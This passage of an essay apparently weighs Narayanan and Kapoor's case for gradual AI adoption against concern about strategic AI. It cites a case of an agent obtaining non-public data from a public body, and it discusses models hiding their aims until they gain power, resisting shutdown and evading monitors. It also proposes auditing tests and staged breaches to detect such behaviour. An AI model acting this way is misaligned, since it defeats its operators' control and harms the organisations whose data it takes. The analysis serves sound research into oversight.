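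Narayanan and Kapoor have since written, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also admit that governments have done little to improve resilience. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but slow adoption offers equally little protection against an agent that acts on its own. Services Australia had never adopted OpenAI's agent, so caution about adopting AI would not have protected it.

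The Medicare case therefore supports their argument about ordinary security much better than their argument about gradual adoption. The same agent failed to get non-public data from one public body and succeeded at the next, which suggests that ordinary security can stop such an agent where it is in place. Gradual adoption protects only those who do the adopting. Neither argument has yet been tested against a real system that was known to be hiding its aims and waiting.

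### Evidence that would move each side

Narayanan and Kapoor should become less confident if a model with a long clean record started acting against its operators soon after getting more power, and its written reasoning showed that it had been waiting. Other strong evidence against their view would be an agent that reversed a repair or kept itself running after its operators tried to stop it, or a break-in at an organisation with strong, up-to-date defences. They also say the speed of adoption should be watched, and in 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks. If hospitals or banks started handing over such tasks within months and with little supervision, the filter they rely on would be weaker.

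People who expect AI to behave strategically should worry less if auditors can reliably find hidden tendencies. To test this, researchers could plant such tendencies in 20 models and give them to auditors along with 20 ordinary models, without revealing which are which. If the auditors identified all 20 without flagging any ordinary models, the researchers could be 95% confident that the auditors would catch at least 86% of tendencies of that kind. Tendencies that arise in ordinary training might still be harder to find than planted ones.

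Both sides would learn from a similar test of monitoring. A company could stage harmless fake breaches in its agents' runs, without warning the monitoring staff, and measure how long the staff take to find each one. The test would also count the breaches that nobody found, which the public record of incidents leaves out.
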